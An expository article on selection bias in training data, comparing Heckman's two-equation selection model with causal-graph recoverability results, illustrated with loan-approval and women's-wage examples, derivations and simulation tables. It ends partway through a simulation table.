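# Selection bias in training data: Heckman's selection model and Bareinboim and Pearl's recoverability results compared

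## When does a selected training set mislead a predictor?

Selection bias arises when the process that brings cases into a data set is related to the outcome under study, so that the selected cases differ from the wider population in ways that change the results. For example, a bank observes repayment only on loans it granted, and a labour economist observes wages only for people who have jobs. Machine learning has the same problem because a model fits the selected cases and then makes predictions about cases that the same process would have excluded.

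In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman addressed this problem by building a statistical model of the selection process and the outcome together. From 2012, the computer scientists Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl, later joined by Jin Tian, worked out what follows from a diagram of causes and effects without assuming anything about the form of the equations.

### Two repayment rates

Let X stand for the features a predictor takes as input, Y for the outcome, and S for the selection indicator, which equals 1 if a case enters the sample (or its outcome comes to light) and 0 if not. The user of a predictor wants P(y | x), the frequency of outcome y among all members of the target population with features x. Ordinary training estimates P(y | x, S=1), the same frequency among the selected cases. In principle the two are "just loosely connected", as Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) put it in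 *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*. Bayes' rule gives the connection:

P(y | x, S=1) = P(y | x) × P(S=1 | x, y) / P(S=1 | x)

The two frequencies are equal if the last fraction equals 1, which happens when cases with the same features have the same chance of selection whatever their outcome.

Suppose all loan applicants are in the same income band, so that x does not vary. Half of them impress the loan officer (W=1) and half do not (W=0). In the first group 90% would repay, and in the second 60% would. The officer lends to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and within each group, whether an applicant gets a loan is independent of whether they would repay. A thousand applicants then divide as follows.

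| | Applicants | Loans granted | Loans repaid | Would repay if everyone got a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressed the officer (W=1) | 500 | 400 | 360 | 450 |
| Did not (W=0) | 500 | 100 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 420 | 750 |

Of the applicants who receive loans, 84% repay, while 75% of all applicants would repay. The formula gives the same result. The officer lends to 56% of those who would repay, 32% of those who would default, and 50% of applicants overall, so the repayment rate among borrowers is 0.75 × 0.56 / 0.50 = 0.84.

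Adding more granted loans does not narrow the gap. The standard error of the estimated rate falls from about 1.6 percentage points with 500 loans to 0.16 with 50,000, but the estimate stays near 84%. A test set of other granted loans would confirm the wrong figure. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on this problem in lenders' benchmarks, where evaluations on approved applicants misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of credit algorithms across all applicants.

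Whether 84% is a mistake depends on how the bank uses the model. If the officer stays and the model only scores people the officer has already approved, 84% is correct. If the model replaces the officer, it has to score every applicant, and it overstates repayment by 9 points on average. The error is 18 points for applicants the officer would have turned away, 66% of whom would repay. A bank that needs 80% repayment to break even would lend to the whole band and lose money, because only 75% would repay.

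### Selection that the features explain

Suppose instead that the bank lends on income alone. Its loan book now has too few poor applicants, but the borrowers in each income band are a representative sample of that band, so P(y | x, S=1) equals P(y | x). *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992) describes a similar case in a regression of income on schooling. Dropping highly educated people from the sample leaves the estimated effect of schooling unbiased for everyone else, provided the effect is linear and constant. Dropping people who earn more than $15,000 makes the fitted line too flat, because it removes the highest earners at each level of schooling and removes more of them as schooling rises.

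The $15,000 ceiling is what Winship and Mare call explicit selection, where the outcome alone determines who is in the sample. The loan officer's selection is incidental, because the outcome changes the probability of inclusion but doesn't determine it. In both cases, the bias arises because inclusion depends on the outcome.

Selection on the features can still mislead a predictor. *Correcting for Selection Bias and Missing Response in Regression using Privileged Information* (Boeken, de Kroon and colleagues, 2023) explains that uncorrected training converges on the right answer if the model can represent the true relationship. If the model fits a straight line to a curved relationship, the line will fit best where the selected cases lie. The equality of the two frequencies also doesn't apply at feature values where no case is ever selected. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker,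 2026) gives an example from Lending Club, an American online lender. In its 2014 data, the lowest credit score on any funded loan was 662, and 66% of the declined applications fell below that. The data contain no repayment records for those applicants, so any prediction a model makes for them is an extrapolation.

### Observables, unobservables and missing data

Economists sort these cases by asking whether recorded variables account for the selection. Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt (1998) needed the distinction for *An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data*, a study of an American household survey that had lost about half of its original members between 1968 and 1989. They allow for an extra recorded variable z besides the regressors x. Selection is on observables if

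P(S=1 | y, x, z) = P(S=1 | x, z),

so that the outcome has no further bearing on selection once x and z are fixed. If the equation fails, selection is on unobservables.

Selection on observables can still bias a regression that leaves out z. Fitzgerald and colleagues give the example of a study of how earnings depend on education and experience in a sample restricted to certain occupations. Occupation is observed, but the theory concerns earnings given only education and experience, and the restriction distorts that relationship. Likewise, in the loan example, if the bank records the officer's impression with each application, selection is on observables given income and W, but a model trained on income alone still predicts 84%.

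Adding W to the inputs would give correct predictions of 90% and 60%, but somebody would then have to supply W for each new applicant, which is difficult if the officer has left. Boeken and colleagues use the term "privileged information" for a variable that is available in training but absent in use. Such a variable can still help, for instance through importance weighting, which weights each granted loan by the inverse of its chance of approval and here brings the estimate back to 75%.

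Statisticians use a parallel vocabulary that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Boeken and colleagues define its terms for a data set in which only Y can be missing. Y is missing completely at random if S is independent of both X and Y, as when the bank lends by lottery. It is missing at random if S is independent of Y given X, as when the bank lends on income alone. If neither condition holds, Y is missing not at random. Fitzgerald and colleagues equate "missing at random" with selection on observables. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) does the same, and uses "non-ignorable nonresponse" for selection on unobservables.

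The translation is reliable only if everyone holds the same variables fixed. Machine-learning work on Heckman's model, such as *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023), defines "missing not at random" relative to the features used for prediction. By that definition, the loan data are missing not at random for a model that uses only income, but missing at random if the model also uses W.

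Rubin's own definition differs subtly from the independence statement. It requires that each pattern of missing entries not depend on the missing values given the observed ones. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) notes that no graph can represent such a condition in general. When only one variable can be missing, the two conditions are equivalent, because if the chance of refusal does not depend on y, neither does the chance of approval.

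Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that whether outcomes in real loan books are missing at random depends on how the lender decides. They are missing at random if the lender uses only the recorded features and has documented every change of policy. This no longer holds once staff overrule the score for reasons outside the features, such as a court judgment for debt, or once the lender drops a feature that an earlier scorecard used.

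The same study has unusually direct evidence of selection, because Monedo, a company making small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. Among those borrowers, 66% missed payments for at least three months in a row, against 39% of the 39,579 accepted in the ordinary way. These are overall rates, and a lender that ranked applicants well on recorded features alone would also produce a large difference between them. The figures therefore do not establish that P(y | x) differs between the groups.

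Without random approvals, it is hard to tell whether outcomes are missing at random, as Bücker's other data set shows. A German bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. Bücker calls the missingness nonignorable by construction, since the bank declined those it judged most likely to default. That conclusion seems premature, because the bank scored applicants on 13 recorded characteristics. If nothing else affected the decision, applicants with equal characteristics had equal chances of acceptance, and the outcomes are missing at random. An earlier analysis of the same data did estimate that acceptance depended on repayment beyond those characteristics, with a 95% interval for the coefficient from 0.99 to 12.70. But the method works only if one characteristic, months at the current address, predicts repayment, and Bücker finds that it barely does. Boeken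 and colleagues explain that nobody can test whether Y is independent of S when Y is never observed for S=0, so classifying the missingness requires knowledge of how the selection happened.

### Censored and truncated samples

Selected samples also differ in what the analyst knows about the unselected cases. A censored sample includes their covariates but not their outcomes, while a truncated sample includes nothing about them, not even their number. A bank that keeps the application forms of people it refused has a censored sample, but an investor who buys the bank's loan book without those forms has a truncated one.

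An analyst with a censored sample can estimate the probability of selection from the features, because the sample records them for both selected and unselected cases. A truncated sample contains only selected cases, so the probability has to come from another source. Heckman's study of women's wages used a censored sample. According to *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019), it included education, number of children, household assets and other characteristics for both women who worked and women who did not. Work on recoverability usually starts from a truncated sample, in which every available distribution is conditional on S=1, and treats anything known about the whole population as external data.

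The kind of sample doesn't determine whether the selection is harmful. In the loan example, the bank can have every refused applicant's income on file and still get 84%.

### Drawing the selection process

A causal graph makes the assumptions about selection explicit. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Bareinboim and colleagues add a node for S and draw arrows into it from whatever influences entry into the sample. In the loan example, income affects both repayment and approval (X → Y, X → S), and so does W (W → Y, W → S). Here W stands for the trait the officer notices, because the officer's impression doesn't itself affect repayment.

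A path is any chain of arrows linking two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on a path is a collider if two of the path's arrowheads meet at it. Hünermund and Bareinboim give the standard rule that a set of variables blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants in the set. A set that blocks every path between two variables d-separates them, which makes them independent given that set in every distribution that fits the graph, whatever the equations behind the arrows.

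Two paths connect repayment (Y) with approval (S) in the loan graph: Y ← X → S, which runs through income (X), and Y ← W → S. Holding income fixed blocks only the first path, so selection can still bias a model trained on income alone. Holding W fixed as well blocks both paths.

The graph also shows a distortion that appears only when income varies. On the path X → S ← W → Y, S is a collider, so the path is blocked among all applicants but opens when the data contain only borrowers. Suppose that in a higher income band the officer lends to everybody, that half of the applicants impress as before, and that 95% of those who impress repay, compared with 75% of those who do not. Across all applicants, the repayment rate is 85% in the higher band and 75% in the lower. Among borrowers, the rates are 85% and 84%, because only the lower-income borrowers had to impress the officer to get their loans.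 A model trained on the loan book would therefore predict nearly the same repayment rate for both bands.

College admissions seem to have a similar effect. Winship and Mare report that the SAT, an American admissions test, predicts graduation only weakly in studies of students within colleges, but strongly once the analysis includes the stages of selection that put those students there.

If the bank never recorded the officer's impressions, W is an unmeasured common cause of Y and S. By convention, the graph then omits W and joins Y and S with a dashed, double-headed arc. No recorded variable lies on that arc, so no choice of features can block it. Hünermund and Bareinboim draw Heckman's wage problem with the same arc, between earnings and selection into work. In other problems the outcome affects selection, which is drawn as an arrow Y → S. Bareinboim and colleagues mention a training programme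 whose more successful graduates report their earnings more often. For loans, repayment cannot affect selection because the officer decides before anyone repays.

Heckman handles the arc by writing an equation for selection alongside the one for the outcome and assuming that their error terms are jointly normal. He then adds to the outcome equation a correction term proportional to the inverse Mills ratio, which is computed from each case's estimated chance of selection. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl make no assumption about equations or error terms. They ask whether the graph, the selected data and any external data are enough to determine P(y | x), a property they call s-recoverability.

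## How does Heckman's model correct for selection?

The two equations of Heckman's model are:

Outcome: y = xβ + ε

Selection: S = 1 if wγ + u > 0, and S = 0 otherwise

Here x is the list of features that affect the outcome, w is the list of recorded variables that affect selection (usually including x), and β and γ are coefficients. The sum wγ is the selection index. The lower-case w is unrelated to W, the officer's impression in the loan example. If the bank never recorded that impression, it belongs in the error terms ε and u, which stand for everything missing from the data.

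The model assumes that the errors are independent of x and w and follow a joint normal distribution with means of zero, standard deviations of σ and 1, and correlation ρ. Setting the standard deviation of u to 1 does not restrict the model, because S depends only on whether wγ + u is positive, and doubling both terms would leave every S unchanged.

The correlation ρ corresponds to the dashed arc in a causal graph. In the loan example, ρ is positive because the unrecorded impression raises both errors.

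The sign of ρ is harder to guess for wages. In the standard economic account, a woman takes a job if the wage she could earn exceeds her reservation wage, the lowest she would accept. So women with unusually high earning power are more likely to work, unless their reservation wages are even higher. Stata's *heckman*, the entry for the model in that widely used statistics program's manual, gives the example of competence that brings more reward at home than in the labour market. In that case, the women who stay at home could have earned more than the women who work, and ρ is negative.

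### The mean outcome among selected cases

The correction depends on a formula for the average of y among selected cases. Since y = xβ + ε, and selection happens when u > −wγ,

E[y | x, w, S=1] = xβ + E[ε | u > −wγ].

If ρ is zero, the last term is zero and ordinary regression on the selected cases works. Otherwise, joint normality makes it possible to split ε into a part that moves with u and a remainder v that is independent of u and averages zero:

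ε = ρσu + v.

Selection depends on u alone once w is fixed, so v still averages zero among the selected cases. That leaves ρσ times the average of u among cases where u > −wγ. To find this average, integrate u times the standard normal density φ(u) from −wγ upwards, then divide by the probability of being in that range, which is Φ(wγ), the normal cumulative probability. The derivative of φ(u) is −uφ(u), so the integral is simply φ(wγ). The average of u is therefore φ(wγ)/Φ(wγ), the inverse Mills ratio λ(wγ), and

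E[y | x, w, S=1] = xβ + ρσλ(wγ).

The ratio approaches zero as selection becomes nearly certain and grows without limit as selection becomes rare. By the same argument, the average error for unselected cases is −ρσφ(wγ)/Φ(−wγ). When ρσ = 5, the average errors are as follows.

| Selection index | Chance of selection | λ | Average error, selected cases | Average error, unselected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
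| −1 | 16% | 1.525 | +7.6 | −1.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.798 | +4.0 | −4.0 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.288 | +1.4 | −7.6 |

Cases that entered the sample despite a low probability of selection must have had large values of u. When ρ is positive, they tend to have large values of ε too, which makes them the most misleading cases.

The bias also distorts slopes. If each additional unit of a feature raises the outcome by 10 and the selection index by 1, the true average outcome rises by 20 as the index goes from −1 to 1. But the bias shrinks from 7.6 to 1.4, so the average among selected cases rises by only 13.8. A regression on those cases would give a slope of about 7 per unit instead of 10. The two income bands in the loan example showed the same flattening.

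As in the bank example, the right average to use depends on whom the predictions are for. For a random member of the population, the model predicts xβ. For a case like those already selected, it predicts xβ + ρσλ(wγ), and for a case that was not selected, the prediction is lower than xβ if ρ is positive.

### An omitted regressor

In the working paper *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, Heckman (1977) described selection bias as an "ordinary omitted explanatory variable problem". Econometrica published an article on the method under the same title in 1979. A specification error here is a regression equation with the wrong list of variables. Regressing y on x among the selected cases leaves out λ(wγ). Because w and x usually overlap, the missing term is correlated with x, and the coefficients on x absorb part of its effect.

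Treating selection bias as an omitted-regressor problem is useful because an analyst can calculate the missing regressor but not the missing outcomes. If λ is uncorrelated with x, for example because everyone has the same chance of selection, only the intercept is biased. In general, though, Heckman found that the direction of the bias in a slope could not be known in advance.

Selection bias can also make variables with no effect on the outcome seem to have one. In Heckman's example, having children affects whether a woman works but not what employers would pay her. A regression on working women may still show that mothers earn less, but this would not be evidence of discrimination. In the normal model, mothers appear to earn less only if ρ is negative. Mothers of small children are less likely to work, so they have larger values of λ, and a positive ρ would make working mothers look better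 paid.

We can calculate the size of such an effect using a fictional data set in Stata's manual, which covers 2,000 women, of whom 1,343 work. In the fitted model, education and age determine the hourly wage, while marriage and children affect only the chance of working. Both raise that chance, which would be odd in real life. The estimate of ρσ is 4.22. For any 30-year-old with 12 years of education, the model predicts an average wage offer of 18.76. Among women of that age and education who work, it predicts an average of 24.30 for single women without children and 20.71 for married women with two children. The gap of 3.59 between these two groups comes entirely from selection.

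### Estimating the model in two steps

The coefficients in λ(wγ) are unknown, so the analyst has to estimate them first. Greene sets out the usual two-step procedure in *Limited Dependent Variables*, a chapter of his econometrics textbook.

1. Fit a probit model, which takes the probability of selection to be Φ(wγ), to all cases, selected and unselected. Use the estimated γ to calculate λ for each selected case.
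2. Regress y on x and the calculated λ, using the selected cases only. The coefficients on x estimate β, and the coefficient on λ estimates ρσ.

The analyst then predicts for the whole population using xβ without the λ term, which was in the regression only to keep selection from biasing the estimate of β.

The probit step uses the covariates of unselected cases, so it needs a censored sample. The procedure also works much better under the exclusion restriction, which means that some variable in w is absent from x.

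Heckman credited the simple estimator to two other economists, Reuben Gronau and H. Gregg Lewis, who had written about the wages of working women in 1974. Its low cost was part of its appeal at the time. In 1976, Heckman reported that estimating his labour supply model by maximum likelihood had cost $700 in computing, compared with $15 for the simpler methods.

Both ρ and σ can be calculated from the second regression's output, although the regression doesn't estimate them separately. Among selected cases with a given index wγ, the variance of the remaining error is σ²(1 − ρ²δ), where δ = λ(λ + wγ) lies between 0 and 1. The average squared residual therefore understates σ², and adding the average δ times the squared coefficient on λ corrects it. Dividing the coefficient on λ by the resulting estimate of σ gives an estimate of ρ. This calculation doesn't restrict the estimate to between −1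 and 1, and in small samples it sometimes falls outside that range.

### Why the ordinary standard errors are wrong

The standard errors that regression software normally reports are wrong for the second step, because the error variance differs between cases and one of the regressors is itself an estimate from the first step.

The variance σ²(1 − ρ²δ) differs between cases because δ depends on the selection index. With ρ = 0.7, it is 82% of σ² at an index of 1, 69% at 0 and 61% at −1. The cases that were least likely to be selected therefore have the least noise, and they get more weight if the analyst weights cases by their precision, as Heckman considered doing. Importance weighting also gives them more weight, but to make up for similar cases that are missing.

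The other problem is that λ is itself an estimate. Every case's λ is computed from the same estimate of γ, so an error in that estimate shifts all of them together, and the shifts don't average out the way the ordinary formula requires.

The corrected covariance matrix, as Greene gives it, handles both problems:

σ²(X′X)⁻¹ [X′(I − ρ²Δ)X + Q] (X′X)⁻¹, with Q = ρ²(X′ΔW)V(W′ΔX)

Each row of X holds a selected case's features and its λ, and the corresponding row of W holds that case's selection variables. Δ is a diagonal matrix of the δ values, and V is the covariance matrix of the probit coefficients. The term with Δ accounts for the unequal variances, and Q accounts for the uncertainty in γ.

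Heckman asserted that the usual standard errors were too small. Maddala, Lee and Trost (1980), in *Asymptotic Covariance Matrices of Two-Stage Probit and Two-Stage Tobit Methods*, showed that in a related family of models with probit selection, ignoring the heteroscedasticity (unequal error variance) introduced in the first step makes the covariance matrix too small. Greene (1981) corrected Heckman in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, a comment with the same title as Heckman's article. The usual standard errors can be either too small or too large, according to Jaeger's summary of the comment in *Sample Selection-Corrected Estimation*, the notes to a program for the method.

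The formula shows how ordinary standard errors can be too large. Ordinary regression applies the average error variance to every case. If the cases that most influence a coefficient had low chances of selection, their true error variance is below that average, and the ordinary standard error exaggerates the uncertainty. Q always has the opposite effect, so the ordinary standard error can be too large or too small overall.

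Heckman pointed out that an analyst can still use the ordinary t-statistic on λ to test the hypothesis that there is no selection bias. Under that hypothesis ρ = 0, so Q vanishes, the variances are equal, and the whole expression reduces to the ordinary formula. If the test rejects the hypothesis, the ordinary standard errors are not valid for any other inference from the regression.

### Maximum likelihood

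The alternative to two steps is to estimate all the parameters at once, by choosing the values under which the observed data are most probable. Each unselected case contributes ln Φ(−wγ), the log of its probability of being left out. A selected case contributes the log of

[φ((y − xβ)/σ)/σ] × Φ((wγ + ρ(y − xβ)/σ)/√(1 − ρ²)).

The first factor is the density of y in the whole population, and the second is the probability of selection given that outcome. Dividing their product by Φ(wγ), the overall probability of selection, gives the density of y among selected cases. This is the Bayes' rule formula from the start of the comparison of the two repayment rates, with a specific function replacing each unknown.

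The second factor specifies exactly how selection depends on the outcome. For a case with an index of 0 and ρ = 0.7, the chance of selection is 50% if the outcome is just what x predicts, 84% if it is one standard deviation higher, and 16% if it is one standard deviation lower. These chances follow from the assumed normal distribution and the estimated ρ. Nobody observes them directly, because the outcomes of unselected cases are missing.

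Maximum likelihood is more efficient than the two-step method, meaning its estimates vary less in large samples. In Stata's fictional data, maximum likelihood gives an estimate of 4.22 for ρσ (standard error 0.40), while the two-step method gives 4.00 (standard error 0.61). With maximum likelihood, software also keeps ρ between −1 and 1 by estimating a transformed version that can take any value. Greene rejects the argument that the two-step method is safer when the errors aren't normal, because its correction term comes from the same joint normal distribution. In a review of simulation studies, Puhani (2000) also preferred maximum likelihood, except when λ is nearly a linear combination of the other regressors. In that case, he found plain regression on the selected cases more robust than either correction.

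The weakness of maximum likelihood is that the search for the best values can fail. For Heckman's original labour supply model, the likelihood could have several local peaks, so the starting values mattered, and Heckman recommended starting from the two-step estimates. In an example in Stata's manual, with 150 simulated cases, 63 of them selected, the estimate of ρ went to 1, where the likelihood involves a division by zero. This happened even though the data came from a process that satisfied the model exactly, and other random draws from the same process did not cause the problem. According to the manual, the two-step method is generally more stable on problematic data, but an estimate of ρ stuck at its limit leaves little support for using the model at all.

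The two methods can also give rather different answers on real data. Greene fitted a wage equation to a well-known sample of 753 married women, of whom 428 worked. The two-step estimate of ρ was −0.34 and the maximum likelihood estimate was −0.13. The estimated effect of an extra year of education on the hourly wage was 0.417 with the two-step method, 0.457 with maximum likelihood and 0.481 with ordinary regression. Greene calls the differences between the two-step and maximum likelihood estimates surprisingly large, but the gap of 0.04 between their education estimates is less than half the standard error of either. The maximum likelihood estimate of ρ has a standard error of 0.22, so chance could easily produce a value of −0.13 even if ρ were zero. The sample seems to contain too little information for either method to estimate ρ precisely.

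### Outcomes with two values

The derivation of λ assumed a continuous outcome such as a wage, whereas a loan is either repaid or not. It is tempting to fit a probit model for repayment and add λ to the regressors, a shortcut that Greene had once used himself. He now warns against it, because λ is the average error in a linear equation and has no such place in a probit model. If a borrower repays when xβ + ε > 0, with σ set to 1, the correct probability among approved applicants is

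P(y=1 | x, w, S=1) = Φ₂(xβ, wγ, ρ)/Φ(wγ),

where Φ₂ is the cumulative probability of two normal variables with correlation ρ. The numerator is the chance that an applicant both gets a loan and would repay it. Greene cites a 1989 study by Boyes, Hoffman and Lowe that used this kind of model for loan defaults.

The formula reproduces the gap between 75% and 84% in the loan example's lower income band if the correlation ρ is about 0.35. But the bank knows only that it approved half of these applicants and that 84% of those repaid. Its records are equally consistent with a ρ of zero and a repayment rate of 84% among all applicants. To distinguish between these possibilities, the bank needs applicants whose chances of approval differ and an assumption about how those differences relate to repayment.

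### Heckman's study of married women

In Heckman's 1976 application, the correction changed little in one case and exposed a fault in his economic model in another. He used data from the National Longitudinal Survey, which interviewed 5,083 American women aged 30 to 44 in 1967. He kept the 2,253 who were white, lived with their husbands and had usable records. Of these, 701 had worked that year. Some later accounts call all 2,253 "working women", perhaps confusing the phrase with "working sample", the usual term for the cases left after such exclusions.

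The probit step used a woman's education, work experience, number of children under six, household assets and husband's wage to predict whether she worked. Each young child lowered the selection index by 0.45, and each year of experience raised it by 0.08. Only education and experience entered the wage equation, whose outcome was the logarithm of the hourly wage.

The coefficient on λ in the wage equation was about 0.10, with a t-statistic of 1.52, so Heckman could not reject the hypothesis of no selection bias. The estimated return to a year of schooling was 6.8% without the correction and 6.9% with it. Gronau, by contrast, had found significant selection bias in wages.

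Heckman's coefficient of 0.10 means that working women with even odds of having a job earned about 8% more than women with the same schooling and experience could earn on average. The evidence is weak, because the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.23 and so includes both no bias and substantial bias.

The equation for annual hours did worse. Heckman assumed that a woman's hours were a fixed positive multiple of the gap between her market wage and her reservation wage. The same gap determined whether she worked at all, so the error in the hours equation was a positive multiple of u. The coefficient on λ therefore had to be positive, but the estimate was negative and statistically significant.

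Another coefficient had the wrong sign. In the model, experience affects hours only by raising the market wage. Each year of experience did raise wages by about 2%, but it also went with 79 fewer hours of work. Dividing −79 by 0.0203, the coefficient on experience in the wage equation, gives a constant of proportionality of about −3,900, which should be positive under the theory. The precision-weighted version of the two-step method and maximum likelihood also gave nearly the same answers in the wage equation but not in the hours equation.

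Heckman noted that he could have avoided the problem by using a different estimator that forces the constant to be positive. Instead, he concluded that the link between working at all and working long hours was looser than he had assumed, and he developed a more general model with a separate equation for hours. He attributed the looser link to the fixed costs of work, such as commuting time and child care, which may make a mother less likely to take a job but lead her to work longer hours if she does.

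The revised study in Heckman's 1977 paper complicates that explanation. It used 1,735 women from the same survey, 812 of whom had worked in 1966, and measured hours differently, as annual earnings divided by the hourly wage. With experience treated as before, the coefficient on λ in the hours equation was −202, with a t-statistic of only 0.67. Heckman then allowed for the possibility that the unrecorded traits that lead a woman to work now had also led her to work in the past. He replaced her actual experience with a value predicted from other characteristics, and the coefficient became 2,401, with a t-statistic of 2.36 and the positive sign that the original theory required.

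The new measure of hours also reversed Heckman's view of fixed costs. He now rejected a model in which they were the main factor, but reported that he would have accepted it with the conventional measure, usual weekly hours times weeks worked. In the 1977 study, he again found little sign of selection bias in wages and judged the uncorrected wage equation the best one. The correction for hours had therefore depended heavily on how he measured hours and how he treated experience, two choices that have nothing to do with selection.

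The correction greatly changed some estimates, including the effect of having a child under six. In the regression on working women without λ, having a child under six was associated with working 141 fewer hours a year. With λ, the figure was 925. Heckman's explanation was that mothers of small children who keep their jobs are unusually attached to working, so comparing them with other working women hides most of the effect of a small child on a given woman's hours. When he combined this effect with the change in who works, he got a reduction of 207 hours, fairly close to the uncorrected 141.

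Heckman was less comfortable with the correction's effect on the estimated elasticity of labour supply, the percentage change in hours for a 1% change in the wage. It rose from 2.0 to 4.5, which he thought seemed too large. An analyst can use the uncorrected regression to predict how average hours differ between working women with and without small children, but needs the corrected one to predict how much less a particular woman would work if she had a child and kept her job.

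## What must be true for Heckman's correction to work?

Given enough data, Heckman's correction recovers the right coefficients if the analyst has covariates for the unselected cases, the errors are jointly normal, and both equations contain the right variables in the right form. In practice it also needs an exclusion restriction, although the math doesn't strictly require one. Econometricians have argued since the 1980s about how inaccurate the estimates become when one of these conditions fails, and much of the later work on the model tries to avoid assuming normality.

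### Covariates for the unselected cases

The probit step needs a censored sample, so a variable observed only for selected cases can't go into the selection equation, however relevant it is. Mroz (1987), in *The Sensitivity of an Empirical Model of Married Women's Hours of Work*, faced this problem with the sample of 753 women that Greene later used. The survey recorded the wage on each woman's current job, but only 326 of the 753 had a current wage to report, so Mroz could not use it to predict who worked.

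A truncated sample is enough if a known limit on the outcome decides who enters the sample, like the $15,000 ceiling in the schooling example. The analyst can then fit a truncated normal regression to the selected cases alone. When selection depends on a loan officer's judgement, the analyst doesn't know the rule. Without data on the refused applications, the analyst would have to estimate the selection coefficients from the shape of the outcome distribution among borrowers, which depends even more on the normality assumption.

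### Normal errors

The two-step method assumes less about normality than maximum likelihood does. Winship and Mare point out that it needs u to be normal, which gives the formula for λ, and the average of ε to be linear in u. ε can otherwise have any distribution, including a skewed one. Maximum likelihood would fail in some cases where the two-step method still works, so Greene's objection to the two-step method is too strong.

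Most of the early evidence on non-normal errors came from the simpler problem of estimating the mean of an outcome that goes unrecorded beyond some limit. In the studies that Winship and Mare review, wrongly assuming normality caused substantial bias even when the true distribution was the logistic, which looks much like the normal. The estimate could be worse than the plain average of the observed cases. The bias was minimal when 75% of the sample was complete. At 50% it was substantial for truncated samples but not for censored ones, and below 50% it was substantial in almost every case. In 1992 Winship and Mare knew of no study that had directly tested the standard selection model in this way.

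Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, give an example closer to Heckman's model, in which every case falls into one of two groups, each with its own outcome equation. They generated 1,000 cases with strongly skewed errors, true slopes of 1 and true intercepts of 0, then fitted the normal model by maximum likelihood without an instrument. For one group, the model gave a slope of 0.82 and an intercept of −0.55, each with a standard error of about 0.06. Ordinary regression on that group gave 0.78 and −0.61, so the correction removed very little of the bias. The model also estimated the correlation between the errors at 0.16, when the true value was 0.81.

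In a similar simulation with an instrument, the intercept for that group was still wrong by 0.71. Such an error shifts every prediction by the same amount, which matters more to a bank setting a lending threshold than to an economist interested only in slopes.

### The selection equation

Mistakes in the selection equation also carry over into the correction. If the index leaves out a variable or has the wrong form, or if the spread of u differs between cases, λ is wrong by a different amount for each case. Winship and Mare observe that researchers often lack a strong reason for the variables they choose for the selection equation.

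In the 1980s, Robert LaLonde compared statistical estimates of the effect of job training on wages with the results of experiments that had assigned people to training at random. His comparison is an unusually good test of how much the choice of variables in the selection equation matters. Methods closely related to Heckman's came closer to the experimental results than ordinary regression did, but they often missed by a wide margin, and their estimates changed with the variables chosen. The samples were small and the standard errors large, so the comparison is not decisive evidence against the method. It does suggest that an analyst without an experiment to check against would have had trouble choosing the right version.

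Some published failures are mistakes in applying the method. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, reviewed its use in criminology and found important errors in the vast majority of studies. Some researchers used a logit model in the first step, which assumes a different distribution for u, and some calculated λ incorrectly.

### Why λ is not enough without an instrument

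If the same variables appear in both equations, the second step regresses y on x and λ(xγ). If λ were a straight line, λ(xγ) would be collinear with x and the regression would have no unique solution. Because λ is curved, the solution is unique, and in this sense the normal model identifies ρσ and β without an exclusion restriction. However, λ is only slightly curved over much of its range.

In the earlier example, each unit of the feature raises the outcome by 10 and the selection index by 1, and ρσ = 5. Suppose the selected cases are spread evenly over five values of the index, and the true average outcome is 0 at an index of 0. A straight line accounts for 98.9% of the variation in λ across these values, so a model with no selection bias and a slope of 6.9 fits the selected cases almost as well as the true model, whose slope is 10.

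| Selection index | Selected cases, true model | All cases, true model | Selected and all cases, straight line without selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.4 | −10 | −2.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.7 | −5 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 10 | 11.2 |

The two models never differ by more than 0.3 for selected cases, but for the whole population they differ by more than 7 at the bottom of the range, where most of the unselected cases are.

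If ρ = 0.7, individual outcomes have a standard deviation of about 7 around their average, and about 2,800 selected cases are needed for the expected t-statistic on λ to reach 2. With 500 selected cases, the corrected slope has a standard error of about 3.7, which is larger than the bias of 3.1 that the correction removes. These figures are optimistic because they ignore the error in estimating γ.

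More data would reduce the noise, but the analyst could still mistake a curved outcome equation for selection bias. If the feature had slightly increasing returns and there were no selection bias, the averages among selected cases could match the second column, and the regression would give an estimate of 5 for ρσ. To rule this out, the analyst has to know that the outcome equation is exactly linear, and Winship and Mare note that there is seldom a substantive reason to believe in the particular shape of λ either.

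An instrument provides a comparison that doesn't depend on this curvature. Suppose a bank randomly assigns applications to strict and lenient officers. Applicants with the same features then have different chances of approval for a reason unrelated to repayment. In the numerical example, if two groups have the same x but indices of −1 and 1, their average outcomes among selected cases differ by 5 × (1.525 − 0.288) = 6.2. Without selection on unobservables, these averages would be equal.

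But the exclusion restriction must also be true. If the lenient officers also gave borrowers better advice that raised the outcome by 1, the model would count that difference as selection and misestimate ρσ by about 0.8. Toomet and Henningsen note that the two requirements tend to conflict, since whatever strongly affects selection often affects the outcome too. Heckman left young children out of his wage equation, reasoning that employers don't pay mothers less, but mothers may accept lower pay for convenient hours.

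### How serious is the collinearity?

Toomet and Henningsen ran three simulations with normal errors, each with 500 cases, a true slope of 1 and a true ρ of −0.7. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Design | Range of selection index | Estimated slope | Estimated ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an instrument | 0 to 1 | 0.73 (0.16) | −0.54 (0.15) |
| Without an instrument | 0 to 1 | 1.40 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.73) |
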